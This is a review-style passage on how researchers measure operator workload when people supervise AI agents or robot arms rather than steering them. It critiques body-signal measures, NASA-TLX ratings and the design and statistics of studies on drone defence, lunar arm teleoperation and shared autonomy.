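Operators can be more aware of their surroundings yet supervise an agent less well. Wright and colleagues tested this awareness by questioning operators during missions, and the group given the most information scored highest. But that group let through more of the agent's mistakes than the group given reasons alone. The researchers think these operators probably gained awareness by neglecting other duties, including the choice of route. A high score on such questions therefore doesn't establish that workload is low or that the operator is attending to the right things.

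### Body signals

Researchers can record body signals continuously without asking the operator anything. But each signal also responds to factors other than workload, and several of those factors differ between steering and supervising.

Pupils widen as mental load rises. An infrared camera can record them from a distance, and Wright and colleagues took 120 measurements a second. Pupils also widen with interest, and their measured size depends on the eye's angle and distance from the screen. Bright light narrows them, and changes in light can alter their diameter by several millimetres. The largest difference between groups in the convoy research was about a third of a millimetre, so a brighter map on one screen could easily hide or create an effect of that size.

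Heart rate variability is the variation in the gaps between heartbeats, which electrodes on the chest can record. Researchers usually take low variability as a sign of high load, but Matthews and colleagues cite simulation studies in which harder work raised variability. Exercise, emotional stress and breathing also affect it, and talking changes breathing. People differ in fitness and health, so researchers compare each person's readings with their own resting readings.

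Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and software calculates the power in different frequency bands. Theta power, at about 4 to 7 cycles a second, tends to rise over the front of the head when a task needs more mental control. Alpha power, at about 8 to 12, tends to fall, particularly at the back. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, preferred theta because alpha also changes with fatigue, rest and loss of interest, all of which are likely in a supervisor on a long shift. Because muscles and eye movements also produce voltages, they limited people to mouse clicks and kept the answer buttons in one place, which isn't possible when the task is steering.

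Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying in the front of the brain. Oxygenated blood usually increases there with load. In *Beyond Cognitive Load*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2025) used a headband with 16 channels for the brain and two for other changes, such as blood flow in the scalp, which they subtracted. They asked participants to keep their heads still, and excluded four of the 20 because of faulty sensors or unusual signals. They also filtered out changes faster than one cycle in ten seconds to remove the heartbeat and breathing, which makes the method a poor choice for measuring load during brief events, such as a three-second countdown to veto a path. High oxygenation is hard to interpret alone, so they combined it with task scores. A person who scores well with little activation is working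 efficiently, while high activation with a poor score may mean overload.

Joystick control and supervision disturb body signals in different ways, so the disturbances don't cancel out when researchers compare the two. Moving the stick can raise the heart rate and add muscle noise to the EEG. A supervisor may give spoken commands, which disturb breathing and use the jaw muscles, or turn to look at something else, which shifts the fNIRS headband. Identical screens and lighting reduce differences in pupil size caused by light. A resting baseline can't correct for hand movement because it contains none. Researchers could add a baseline in which people move the stick along with a recording, without making any decisions, and subtract it from the readings for real steering.

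### When the measures disagree

If all these methods measured the same thing, people with high readings on one would tend to have high readings on the others. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015) with 150 people who monitored a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The participants looked for threats, changes on a display, or both. The researchers recorded ratings, EEG, heart signals, eye movements, fNIRS and ultrasound measurements of blood flow to the brain.

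Fixation length and an EEG index distinguished doing one job from doing two at once, while other measures were better at telling the two single jobs apart. Individual measures were reliable, but a factor analysis, which looks for a hidden variable that would make many measures rise and fall together, found no general workload factor. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, likewise found several factors, each belonging to only one bodily system, so that heart measures agreed mainly with other heart measures.

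Yim and colleagues compared ratings with EEG more directly. For each of 19 people, they trained a program to distinguish an easy memory task from a hard one using theta signals, then used it to estimate workload while the person answered easy, medium and hard questions about charts. NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between the easy questions and each harder set. The EEG estimates did not differ significantly between any of the levels.

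Yim and colleagues suggest that some mental effort is unconscious, so people can't report it. They cite cases in which the rating was low, the EEG estimate was high and theta was strong at the front of the head. But the program made its estimates from theta, so strong theta isn't independent evidence. A simpler possibility is that a program trained on remembering the positions of squares doesn't work well on reading charts. Its 99% accuracy was measured on other parts of the same memory task. When the researchers trained a version on 18 people and tested it on the nineteenth, accuracy averaged 51%, about the same as guessing, and ranged from 0 to nearly 100%.

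The convoy research is weaker evidence that workload measures disagree than its summary implies. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which appears to describe the 60-person experiment above, reports that body measures disagreed with overall NASA-TLX scores and that giving operators the most information increased their effort. In the full report, neither the overall ratings nor any of the eye measures differed significantly between groups, and only 12 people in each group had complete eye data. Average effort ratings were slightly lower in the groups that got explanations, at 71 with reasons and 72 with the most information, compared with 76 without reasons.

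A second experiment with 60 other people gave operators more information about both routes. This time ratings and pupils moved roughly together:

| What the operator received | NASA-TLX score | Pupil diameter | Threats spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 67.0 | 3.77 mm | 45 |
| Suggestion and reasons | 62.8 | 3.43 mm | 48 |
| Suggestion, with the fullest explanation | 61.5 | 3.48 mm | 40 |

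The ratings still didn't differ significantly, but pupils were significantly wider without reasons than with them. In the secondary task of spotting threats, however, people with the fullest explanation spotted about seven fewer threats than people with a shorter one, although they rated their workload slightly lower. The difference in threats spotted fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), so it is a hint that long explanations use up spare capacity without feeling like more work.

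### Why they disagree

Poor measurement is the least troubling explanation. Light, movement and small samples could all hide real agreement between the measures, and Yim and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. The 2015 study fits it less well, because its measures were reliable, and mostly noisy measures would not have been. A reliable measure can still have a steady bias, though, since a person whose pupils are always wide will have wide pupils in every session.

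That suggests a statistical explanation. Suppose a harder task widens one operator's pupils from 3.0 to 3.3 mm and raises their workload rating from 60 to 80, while another operator's pupils widen from 5.0 to 5.3 mm and their rating rises from 20 to 40. Both measures rise with difficulty in both people, but the person with wider pupils gives lower ratings. In the 2019 review, Matthews and colleagues say the evidence of agreement may be stronger when researchers look at changes within each person. The 2015 study offers some support, since an analysis of changes between low and high load linked heart rate variability with oxygen in the front of the brain. But it linked only those two measures, which is far from showing a general factor.

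The measures may also detect different things. Keeping watch involves several brain systems, which maintain the goal, detect the need for more effort and redirect attention, and a harder task needn't affect them all equally. According to the 2019 review, ratings respond more to the number of tasks than to the difficulty of carrying out a movement or to competition between tasks for the same resources. Ratings might therefore understate how much workload falls when an operator stops using a difficult joystick, but clearly show the increase when the same operator has a second robot to watch.

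Matthews and colleagues also propose that a workload rating is a judgement about oneself, influenced by motives. Someone at work may prefer a moderate rating, because a low one suggests laziness and a high one exploitation. If so, better sensors wouldn't make ratings agree with body signals.

De Winter has defended the most radical view, that there may be no single thing called workload to measure. On this view, a NASA-TLX score is just the result of filling in the questionnaire, and it is useful if it predicts something important, such as errors. It predicts performance only moderately well. Higher overall ratings went with significantly worse performance in four of the ten comparisons that Matthews and colleagues collected. Among 150 people supervising a simulated ground vehicle, the correlation between ratings and performance was −0.23 for detecting changes and −0.02 for detecting threats.

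The best-supported conclusion is that the measures aren't interchangeable, though most of them respond to some change in the work. A claim that supervision lowers workload should therefore name the measure, and it is much more convincing if ratings and a well-chosen secondary task both support it.

### Matching the measure to the job

How long each part of a supervisor's job lasts and how much movement it involves largely determine which measures can detect it. Watching can last for hours, while a takeover may last only seconds and ends with the operator's hand on the control stick.

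| Measure | Part of supervision it can detect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detection response task | Load while watching; load during takeovers, averaged over many | Competition for the hand during correction |
| Share of time in control | Correcting | Hides the number of takeovers |
| Number of interventions | Deciding to step in | Meaningless without a count of the agent's errors |
| Length of interventions | Taking over, correcting and handing back, combined | Long periods may reflect caution |
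| Response time to an error | Noticing, deciding and starting to take over | Includes the time to reach the controls |
| Eye movements | Watching, and checking the agent after handing back | Looking without thinking |
| SAGAT | What the operator knows while watching or just before a takeover | Interrupts the work and relies on memory |
| SPAM | Spare capacity and knowledge while watching | Questions direct attention |
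| Pupil size | Short peaks while deciding or taking over | Light and changes of screen |
| Heart rate variability | Load over several minutes of watching | Movement, stress and speech |
| EEG theta and alpha | Watching and deciding, with little movement | Muscle activity; alpha also changes with fatigue |
| fNIRS | Longer periods of deciding or correcting | Head movement; too slow for brief events |

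## Comparing supervision with direct control fairly

If people get more practice or better machines when they supervise than when they control directly, neither a questionnaire nor a sensor can show which change made the job easier, so the comparison isn't fair. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem. In its experiment, people defended a simulated airport with five drones, first by directing all five themselves and then by correcting agents that had already learned the job. They reported a much lower workload when correcting. That result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the statistics suggest.

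### The airport experiment

The simulator displays the airport on a flat map. One enemy drone starts about a kilometre from a restricted zone, and five defending drones start near the zone. The defenders win if one of them gets within ten metres of the enemy, close enough to disable it, before it enters the zone. No drone flies faster than ten metres a second, so a defender that falls behind is unlikely to catch up, and whoever directs the defenders has to predict the enemy's route. The workload results come from the harder of two versions, in which the enemy flies to the zone through a randomly chosen point.

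To take control of a drone, the person right-clicks to select it and left-clicks the map to set a *waypoint*. Software then flies the drone there by the shortest route. The person can add or delete waypoints, pause the simulation, or run it at two or five times normal speed. When the drone has no waypoints left, control returns automatically to its own agent. This is a mild form of direct control, since the person sets the waypoints but doesn't steer the drone between them.

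Islam and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. Each agent turns its drone left or right according to where the enemy and the restricted zone are. It has no direct information about the other four defenders, so a person who can see all five on the map may still be able to help.

Participants watched instructional videos and then directed all the drones for 30 to 40 episodes, each consisting of one attack. They filled in the NASA-TLX, corrected trained agents for another 30 to 40 episodes, and filled it in again. Each round took 30 to 40 minutes. Of the 30 people who consented, 11 finished. About 90% of participants were familiar with AI and games, but about 80% had no experience of drone control or defence.

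Ratings on five of the six NASA-TLX scales differed significantly between the two jobs. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every rating of one job with every rating of the other. U is the number of pairs in which a given job got the higher rating, with ties counting as half. With 11 ratings of each job there are 121 pairs, so two equally demanding jobs would give a U of about 60. For mental demand U was 113, so directing the drones got the higher rating in about 93% of the pairs.

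| Scale | U, out of 121 | p | Holm's threshold | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 113 | 0.0006 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Frustration | 109.5 | 0.0014 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Effort | 106.5 | 0.0026 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Performance | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Temporal demand | 91.5 | 0.0430 | 0.0250 | No |
| Physical demand | 69.5 | 0.5711 | 0.0500 | No |

The last two columns apply a correction that the researchers didn't make. Running six independent tests at the 5% level gives about a 26% chance of at least one false positive. Holm's method reduces this risk by sorting the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. Temporal demand fails because its p-value of 0.043 is above its threshold of 0.025. The other four significant results remain significant.

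Agents also learned better from corrections than from full demonstrations. Islam and colleagues trained new agents on 500 winning episodes of each kind. Agents that learned from corrections won more than 80% of attacks after 1,000 training episodes, while agents without any examples needed 5,000 or more. In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, Islam (2024) retested these results over five training runs per method. Final win rates averaged 95.3% with corrections, 83.8% with full demonstrations and 74.2% with neither. Every run with corrections had a higher final win rate than any run with demonstrations.

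Some of that advantage could have come from the trained agents, which did part of the flying in the corrected episodes. But agents that learned from 500 episodes flown entirely by trained agents reached only 86.2%, so the human corrections probably helped. This finding is more reliable than the workload result because it doesn't depend on the questionnaires.

### What changed besides the control mode

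Everyone directed the drones first and corrected the agents second. By the second round, people had learned the controls, the map and how the enemy behaved, which could make any job feel easier. Islam and colleagues think that people improved with repetition, since the average win rate was 62% in the easy version and 64% in the hard one. Some people may have had a lot of practice, because the 500 winning demonstrations came from 11 people, who would have needed about 780 episodes at a 64% win rate, or an average of 71 each.

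The trained agents also did better than people in the hard version, winning about 80% of episodes by themselves, compared with 64% for people directing the drones. Over 35 episodes, a supervisor who never intervened could expect 28 wins, compared with about 22 for someone who directed everything. People may have been less frustrated in the second round partly because they were winning more.

Islam and colleagues do not report how often people intervened or how many episodes the human-agent teams won, so the low workload ratings could come from skilled supervision or from people sitting back while the agents won. In the thesis, Islam warns that over-reliance on AI can create a false sense of security and make operators less alert. Operators in that state would probably report low effort too.

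The wording of the questionnaire is an even more awkward problem. The appendix gives a modified NASA-TLX, in which people rate how demanding the task was "compared to the previous round", on a 21-point slider from "very low" to "very high". Someone answering after the first round had no earlier round to compare it with, and probably just rated the task itself. If they marked 16 and then found the second task exactly as hard, the literal answer to the second questionnaire would be 11, the middle of the slider, and the results would show a false five-point drop in workload.

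Participants could also pause the attack or change its speed, so their ratings of temporal demand partly reflect a pace they chose. Of the 30 people who consented, 19 didn't finish. The results understate the benefit of supervision if they left because directing five drones was exhausting, but may overstate it if they left because watching agents was dull.

Finally, directing five drones is a demanding baseline. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) cites research in which operators with extensive control tasks could work effectively with two drones, so almost any competent help might feel like a relief to someone directing five.

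### Two ratings from each person

The Mann-Whitney test is meant for two separate groups, so it treats the 22 ratings on each scale as if they came from 22 people. They came from 11 people who gave two ratings each, and people use rating scales very differently. Suppose one person rates directing 18 and correcting 15, while another rates them 9 and 6. Both rate correcting three points lower, but the Mann-Whitney test also compares the second person's 9 for directing with the first person's 15 for correcting, and counts that pair as evidence that correcting is harder. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, uses only the difference between each person's two ratings.

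Ignoring the pairs more often hides a real effect than creates a false one. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives a formula that shows why:

d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

Here d_av is the average difference divided by the ordinary spread of the ratings, d_z is the same difference divided by the spread of people's individual changes, and r is the correlation between each person's two ratings. The two effect sizes are equal when r is 0.5, and d_z is smaller when r is below 0.5. If people who rate one job high also rate the other high, so that r is 0.8, d_z is about 1.6 times as large as d_av, and a paired test is much more likely to detect the difference. For the airport experiment, r is hard to guess because the modified questions may have led people to use the slider differently the second time.

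Islam and colleagues offer their data on request, so the paired test could be run without a new experiment. If all 11 people rated mental demand lower when correcting, an exact signed-rank test would give a p-value of about 0.001, the lowest possible with 11 people and low enough to pass Holm's strictest threshold. However, a paired test can't remove the effects of practice or wording, because both are already in the ratings.

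### A better experiment

The simplest improvement is to have half the participants supervise first. This is called *counterbalancing*, and it is common in medicine. *The Use and Reporting of the Cross-Over Study Design in Clinical Trials* examined 218 trials in which patients received more than one treatment, and 157 of those trials gave two treatments in random order. Robotics researchers also use counterbalancing. In *Gesture First, LLM-Assisted Voice Complement* (2025), an experiment on remotely controlling a robot arm, half the participants began with gestures alone and half with gestures and voice commands.

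To see how counterbalancing works, suppose that directing the drones produces a workload score of 60, supervision lowers it by 5, and practice lowers whichever job comes second by 10:

| Order | Directing | Supervising | Apparent benefit of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing first | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Supervising first | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| Average of both orders | 55 | 50 | 5 |

An experiment that used only the first order would report three times the true benefit. The average of the two orders is correct only if practice helps equally in both directions. Directing drones might teach people much more about supervising them than supervising teaches about directing.

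Researchers can check for this by testing whether the benefit depends on the order. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) reports seven such tests, none of them significant, and therefore ignores order. These results are only modestly reassuring, because the test needs a large sample. Brysbaert recommends about 130 people for a medium-sized effect.

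The experiment should also vary the agents' skill separately from the control mode. One group of agents should win about 64% of attacks, as people do, so that supervisors don't also get a better team. Other groups could be worse or much better. This doesn't require new training methods, because agents pass through a range of skill levels as they learn. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saved a copy of their drone agents every ten training episodes. An experimenter could choose copies with the right win rates. If workload drops only when the agents are excellent, the benefit comes more from their skill than from supervision.

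A watch-only condition would separate the load of watching from the load of intervening. Participants would see the same attacks but could not place waypoints. They would press a key whenever they wanted to step in, which would give them a reason to keep paying attention. Their teams' win rate would also show how often the agents win alone. If supervised teams win no more often, the supervisors aren't helping, however light their workload.

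A secondary task that leaves the mouse hand free, such as answering tones aloud, would test whether lower workload ratings reflect spare capacity. Researchers could count clicks and interventions from the simulator's records.

Failures should be rarer and harder to spot than in the original. Agents that lose a fifth of one-minute attacks fail every five minutes on average, which is too often to test a supervisor's vigilance. Arabneydi and colleagues describe a suitable rare failure, in which three enemy drones attack and the two closest to the restricted zone are decoys. The decoys fooled the trained agents, and the defenders won only when a human operator helped. The researchers demonstrated this with one operator and didn't measure the operator's workload.

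If decoy attacks came at random in 1% of episodes, about 30% of supervisors would see none in a two-hour session of 120 episodes. It would be better to schedule one or two at times participants can't predict. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of people checking the work of AI agents, is a good model. It placed errors at early, middle or late steps and gave each person one trial without an error, so participants couldn't assume that something would always go wrong. Some periods at the airport should likewise have no attack. Supervisors would have time to get bored during two hours of mostly empty sky, which they probably don't during a quick succession of one-minute attacks.

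### How many people it needs

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A common choice is a d_z of 0.5, where the average change is half the standard deviation of individual changes. For example, workload scores might fall by an average of 8 points from direct control to supervision, with a standard deviation of 16. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 69% of people would report a lower workload when supervising.

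For a paired comparison, the required number is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d_z)² + 1.96² / 2

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the aim of 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The last term is a small correction because researchers must estimate the spread from their own sample. With a d_z of 0.5, the formula gives 31.4 + 1.9 = 33.3, so the experiment needs 34 people. Brysbaert gives the same figure, along with 52 people for an effect of 0.4 and 24 for an effect of 0.6. He considers 0.4 the safer assumption for most psychological research.

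An experiment with 11 people has only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. A paired test on that many people reaches significance only if the effect in the sample is at least 0.67, so if the true effect is 0.5, every significant result overestimates it.

Thirty-four people is the minimum for one comparison on one measure, which the researchers should choose in advance. Testing all six NASA-TLX scales with a strict correction raises the number to about 52. Adding conditions can require far more people. Brysbaert recommends 195 to confirm that directing is harder than supervising and supervising is harder than watching, with an effect of 0.5 between directing and watching. Several small experiments with two conditions each would be more practical than one that includes every condition. If people drop out at the same rate as in the airport experiment, researchers would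 have to recruit about 93 to end up with 34.

### Why the result is still plausible

Whether the agents' skill is a flaw in the comparison depends on the question being asked. A researcher studying how supervision itself affects workload has to hold skill constant, but an airport choosing between these two arrangements doesn't, because it would get the skilled agents and the supervisor's role together. For the airport, the main doubts are about practice, wording and the people who left.

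Supervision probably also takes much less work than direct control here. Someone directing five drones has to predict the enemy's route and place at least one waypoint for each drone, which takes ten clicks or more in an attack that lasts about a minute. Someone supervising agents that lose one attack in five would ideally step in about once every five minutes. Even a nervous supervisor who intervenes three times as often as necessary makes far fewer decisions. Watching for mistakes adds some work, but probably less than planning five routes.

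The pattern of ratings fits this explanation. Mental demand changed the most, while physical demand hardly changed, as we would expect when both jobs use the same mouse. Supervision seems to have relieved operators of much of the planning here, whereas in the robot arm example it mainly reduced manual work.

The airport experiment is therefore reasonable early evidence that supervising several competent agents takes less effort than directing them all, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much less. The result may not carry over to a single machine. An operator with one drone has only one route to plan, so an agent can save them less work, and the effort of watching it could cancel out more of that saving.

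## One operator and one agent

An agent that helps one operator run one robot can take over steering the arm, lining up its gripper and closing it at the right moment. But the operator then has to predict what the agent will do, check what it has done, work out who is moving the arm at any moment and settle any conflict over control. Workload falls when the work removed is more demanding than the work added. Experiments on one operator and one agent probably disagree in large part because the amounts of work removed and added differ so much between them.

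### An agent that rarely errs

*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* tested a simulated arm that, under supervisory control, did nearly all of the steering and gave people little to check. Sixteen people in virtual reality headsets used the arm to move rocks onto a platform in lunar gravity, three rocks per trial. Under manual control, they steered with a game controller throughout. Under supervisory control, they looked at a rock, which lit up, and pressed a button to confirm it. The arm then approached the rock, closed its gripper and lifted it by itself. They also chose where to put the rock by looking and pressing the button.

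The experiment also varied how hard the rocks were to place and how much monitoring people had to do. The rocks were 5 to 10 centimetres across. In the easy version, a rock could land anywhere on a platform 30 centimetres square. In the precise version, it had to land in a 10-centimetre cell. While working, people heard no messages, a routine "connection test" that they acknowledged with either of two buttons, or alarms for high temperature and low oxygen that each needed a different button. The messages came every 8 to 15 seconds. After practising until they could complete the task in both modes, everyone did all 12 combinations in a counterbalanced order.

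| | Manual control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Time per rock | 47.65 s | 18.43 s |
| Time spent grasping | 27.8 s | 6.6 s |
| Time spent placing | 19.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Raw NASA-TLX | 32.54 | 18.26 |
| Gaze shifts per minute | 49.98 | 27.73 |
| Share of gaze on the gripper | 32% | 8% |
| Average error, easy placement | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average error, precise placement | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
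| Successful precise placements | 93.8% | 87.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the time saved came from grasping. The eye data suggest this is because people who steered kept looking back and forth between the gripper, the rock and the platform to line them up, while supervisors mostly stopped watching the gripper and looked at the platform. Supervisors' workload score of 18.26 is not far above the 12 to 15 that Grier found for people who were only waiting. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in workload is 4 to 24 points, which is wide but excludes zero.

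The messages slowed manual control more than supervision. In easy placement, routine messages added 12% to the time per rock under manual control and 2% under supervision, while alarms added 20% and 7%. In precise placement with alarms, the difference between the modes nearly disappeared. People answered the messages about equally fast and accurately in both modes, so supervision seems to have left them some spare capacity. But part of the slowing under manual control could have come from answering on the same controller they were steering with.

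Precise placement failed one time in sixteen under manual control and one time in eight under supervision. An operator steering the arm can correct the rock's position until the gripper opens, whereas a supervisor commits to a point chosen by eye, and any error in the eye tracker or the arm's movement goes uncorrected. Supervision was faster, however, taking about 19 seconds per placement compared with 52 by hand. If operators had to start again after every failure, each success would take about 22 seconds under supervision and 55 by hand. Supervision is therefore much quicker when the operator can pick up a misplaced rock and try again, but its higher failure rate is a serious disadvantage if a dropped sample is lost for good.

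People filled in one questionnaire for each control mode, after all 12 trials, so their answers don't show whether supervision was also less work in the precise version, where it did worse. The timing was also slightly uneven, because the clock started at the person's first steering movement under manual control, but when the arm reached its waiting position under supervision. The biggest limitation is that the simulator gave the arm the exact position of every rock. A real arm would have to find the rocks with cameras, and its operator would have more mistakes to look out for.

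The lunar experiment also changed two things at once, since supervisors had a more autonomous arm and an easier way to give commands. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) separates these effects. NASA-TLX scores fell when people switched from a joystick to a touchscreen, and fell again under supervisory control. Some of the reduction in workload that researchers attribute to autonomy may therefore come from replacing an awkward joystick.

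### Steadying the hand and aligning the tip

Most of the work in handling tiny objects under a microscope is aligning the tool. In *Learning From a Steady Hand*, Tian, Huber and colleagues (2026) had eight people suck up tiny beads with a fine pipette and carry them across the field of view, as a stand-in for handling egg cells and embryos. The suction was weak, so the tip had to almost touch the bead. Each person did the task freehand, by guiding a robot that held the pipette and damped their tremor, and by bringing the tip into view, clicking on a target and letting an agent align the tip and set its depth.

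The mean NASA-TLX score was 72.8 freehand, 39.7 with the steadying robot and 9.1 with the agent. The robot's steadying accounts for about 33 points of the drop and the agent's alignment for about 31. Comparing only freehand work with the agent would have been a weaker design, because the whole drop would have seemed to come from the agent.

Eight people are enough to show that the agent made the job feel easier. The average score was 64 points lower with the agent, and the standard deviation between people was 15 points freehand and 3 with the agent. The confidence interval for the drop depends on how each person's two scores are correlated, which can't be determined from the published averages. Even under the least favourable assumption about that correlation, the 95% interval is about 49 to 79 points, if the changes are roughly normally distributed.

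The sample of eight can't show much about who benefits. Three were engineers who had used the system before, and five were novices. Novices scored 20 points higher than engineers freehand but only 3 points higher with the agent, so Tian and colleagues suggest that the agent may reduce the difference between them. But both groups' scores fell by about 87.5%, and any two scores near the bottom of a scale will be close together. The sample also doesn't represent embryologists handling living cells.

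The study also has no objective measure of whether people did the job better with the agent. Their ratings of their own performance improved from 66 to 8, on a scale where lower is better, but Tian and colleagues did not compare dropped beads or completion times across the three methods.

### Why an unreliable agent can still help

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm that, unlike the lunar arm and the pipette robot, usually failed when it worked by itself. Its software was a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The study had 14 participants, and its tasks included putting cups on plates in a simulator and stacking cups with a real arm. Without human help, the software succeeded in 8.3% of attempts in both settings.

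People could correct it with a gamepad. The arm's movement was the same kind of weighted sum that Pan and colleagues used, with α (alpha) as the robot's share. When the person left the stick alone, α was 1 and the robot had full control. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for what happened when the person moved it:

- Takeover: α drops to 0, so the person has full control.
- Fixed blending: α is 0.5, so each command counts for half.
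- Agreement-based blending: α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The robot's share is 99.8% when they point the same way, 50% at right angles and 0.2% when they are opposed.

| | Success, simulator | NASA-TLX, simulator | Success, real arm | NASA-TLX, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 44.0% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 36.2 |
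| Fixed blending | 44.0% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 41.2 |

Takeover reduced workload by about 17 points in both settings, even though the robot rarely completed a task alone. Its 8.3% success rate counts only complete tasks, so one bad grasp turns an otherwise good attempt into a failure. In a hypothetical task with five stages, a robot with a 60% chance of getting each stage right would finish the whole task alone in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of attempts. If a person repaired every stage that went wrong, the same robot would still do three of the five stages on average. This example is consistent with how much people steered under takeover, which was 32% of the time in the simulator and 44% with the real arm.

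The arrangement works only if the person can see a failure in time and repair it with little effort, and if the robot can continue from wherever the person leaves it. It suits cups well because anyone can see when a gripper is heading for the wrong one. A robot that sometimes put the wrong pill in a box would be harder to supervise, because the operator would have to read every label, which might take more effort than sorting the pills by hand.

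Fixed blending lowered workload with the real arm but not in the simulator. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one simulated task required people to push against the robot's own motion for a long time. Suppose the robot commands the arm to move left at 4 centimetres a second and the person commands it to move right at the same speed. With equal weights, the commands cancel and the arm stays still. To move it right at 2 centimetres a second, the person has to command 8, and has to keep compensating like this for as long as the two commands conflict. Under takeover, the arm moves at the speed the person commands.

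Blending causes less trouble when the human and the robot have the same goal. Pan and colleagues had 24 people trace a curve displayed on a screen with a robot arm whose own controller followed the curve very accurately. When the robot's share of control was 60 or 80%, people reported less workload and traced the curve better than when it was 0 or 20%. But they were no better at the secondary task of tapping a rhythm from memory, and a measure based on their pupils didn't change either, so these measures didn't show that the help freed any capacity.

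Blending the operator's commands with the agent's isn't clearly better than having them take turns, even when blending causes no conflict. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two methods for driving a telepresence robot and found no significant difference in workload, with or without an additional mental task. Some participants preferred taking turns because they felt more in control.

The workload results in the study by Zhou and colleagues are hard to interpret because workload fell only where success rose. In the simulator, fixed blending had the same success rate as direct control and no lower workload, while the other two methods had higher average success and lower workload. Workload may have fallen because people had less steering to do or because they failed less often. Time limits of 30 and 50 seconds per attempt probably made direct control especially frustrating. In a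 separate test in a simulated kitchen, tripling the time limit raised success under direct control from 47% to 87%.

A case study suggests that the effect of assistance on workload depends heavily on the operator's skill. A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, very experienced with robot arms, did similar tasks with an adapted controller that he moved with his shoulders. With the real arm, his workload was 27.5 under direct control and between 36.7 and 44.2 with the three kinds of assistance, although assistance shortened his task times by 15.5%. He preferred direct control in both settings. He was the only participant and had no training with the assistance, but his scores make sense if steering took him little effort, because the agent then had less work to remove and he still had to deal with its mistakes.

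### The cost of negotiating control

Help can be most tiring when it comes without warning. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) recruited 33 people to control two robot arms by moving two handles while watching a camera view, and analysed the results of 30. Ten had no help. For the other 20, the system sometimes took over one arm and moved it towards an object, which also moved the handle in the person's hand, while the person controlled the other arm. The geometry of the task triggered the help for ten of these people, and for the other ten the trigger was a second of continuous signs of stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness in their face, pulse and movements.

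| Mental workload, 0 to 10 | No help | Help triggered by geometry | Help triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting blocks in a cup | 4.30 | 5.90 | 6.20 |
| Putting test tubes in a rack | 7.40 | 7.90 | 8.00 |

On the block task, which came first, people without help reported the lowest mental load and less physical load. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to learning how the robot behaves and negotiating control with it. The system announced its interventions in pop-up messages, but people were concentrating on the camera view and missed them. Some then felt a handle move unexpectedly and pushed back. Unlike an operator in direct control, someone sharing control with a robot has to notice that it has taken over, guess where it is going and decide whether to let it, while their muscles may tense against the handle.

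The evidence for this effect is suggestive but thin. Liang and colleagues reported averages without testing whether the groups differed significantly, and each person experienced only one arrangement. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, two groups of ten would typically differ by about 0.9 points by chance. The gaps on the block task were 1.6 and 1.9 points. People also rated the block task from memory, after finishing all three tasks.

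The gap shrank to about half a point in the test-tube task. People may have learned the robot's habits by then, or the harder task may have pushed everyone's ratings towards the top of the scale. Poorly timed help may also have added to the mental work of the group whose emotions triggered it, since the system correctly identified which of seven emotional states people were in only 26% of the time. Although both assisted groups reported more mental work than the unassisted group, they also rated their overall control higher.

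In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a study of 24 people, more help from the robot lowered participants' sense that they were causing its movements. The paper proposes the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement as a possible continuous measure of part of this sense. Designers could also use the angle to find where in a task the user and robot conflict.

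Wrong predictions by the agent are one source of conflict. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes assistants that guess which object the user wants and move the arm towards it. When the guess is wrong, the user has to make extra movements to undo the help. Direct control took more joystick inputs and more time, but the user had only their own errors to correct.

Designers can limit the effects of conflicts by letting the agent yield. *SoftNash* (2025) tested virtual fixtures (software guides that push back against the operator's hand) that give way when the operator resists. Moderately soft fixtures were about as accurate as ordinary ones, with less conflict and workload.

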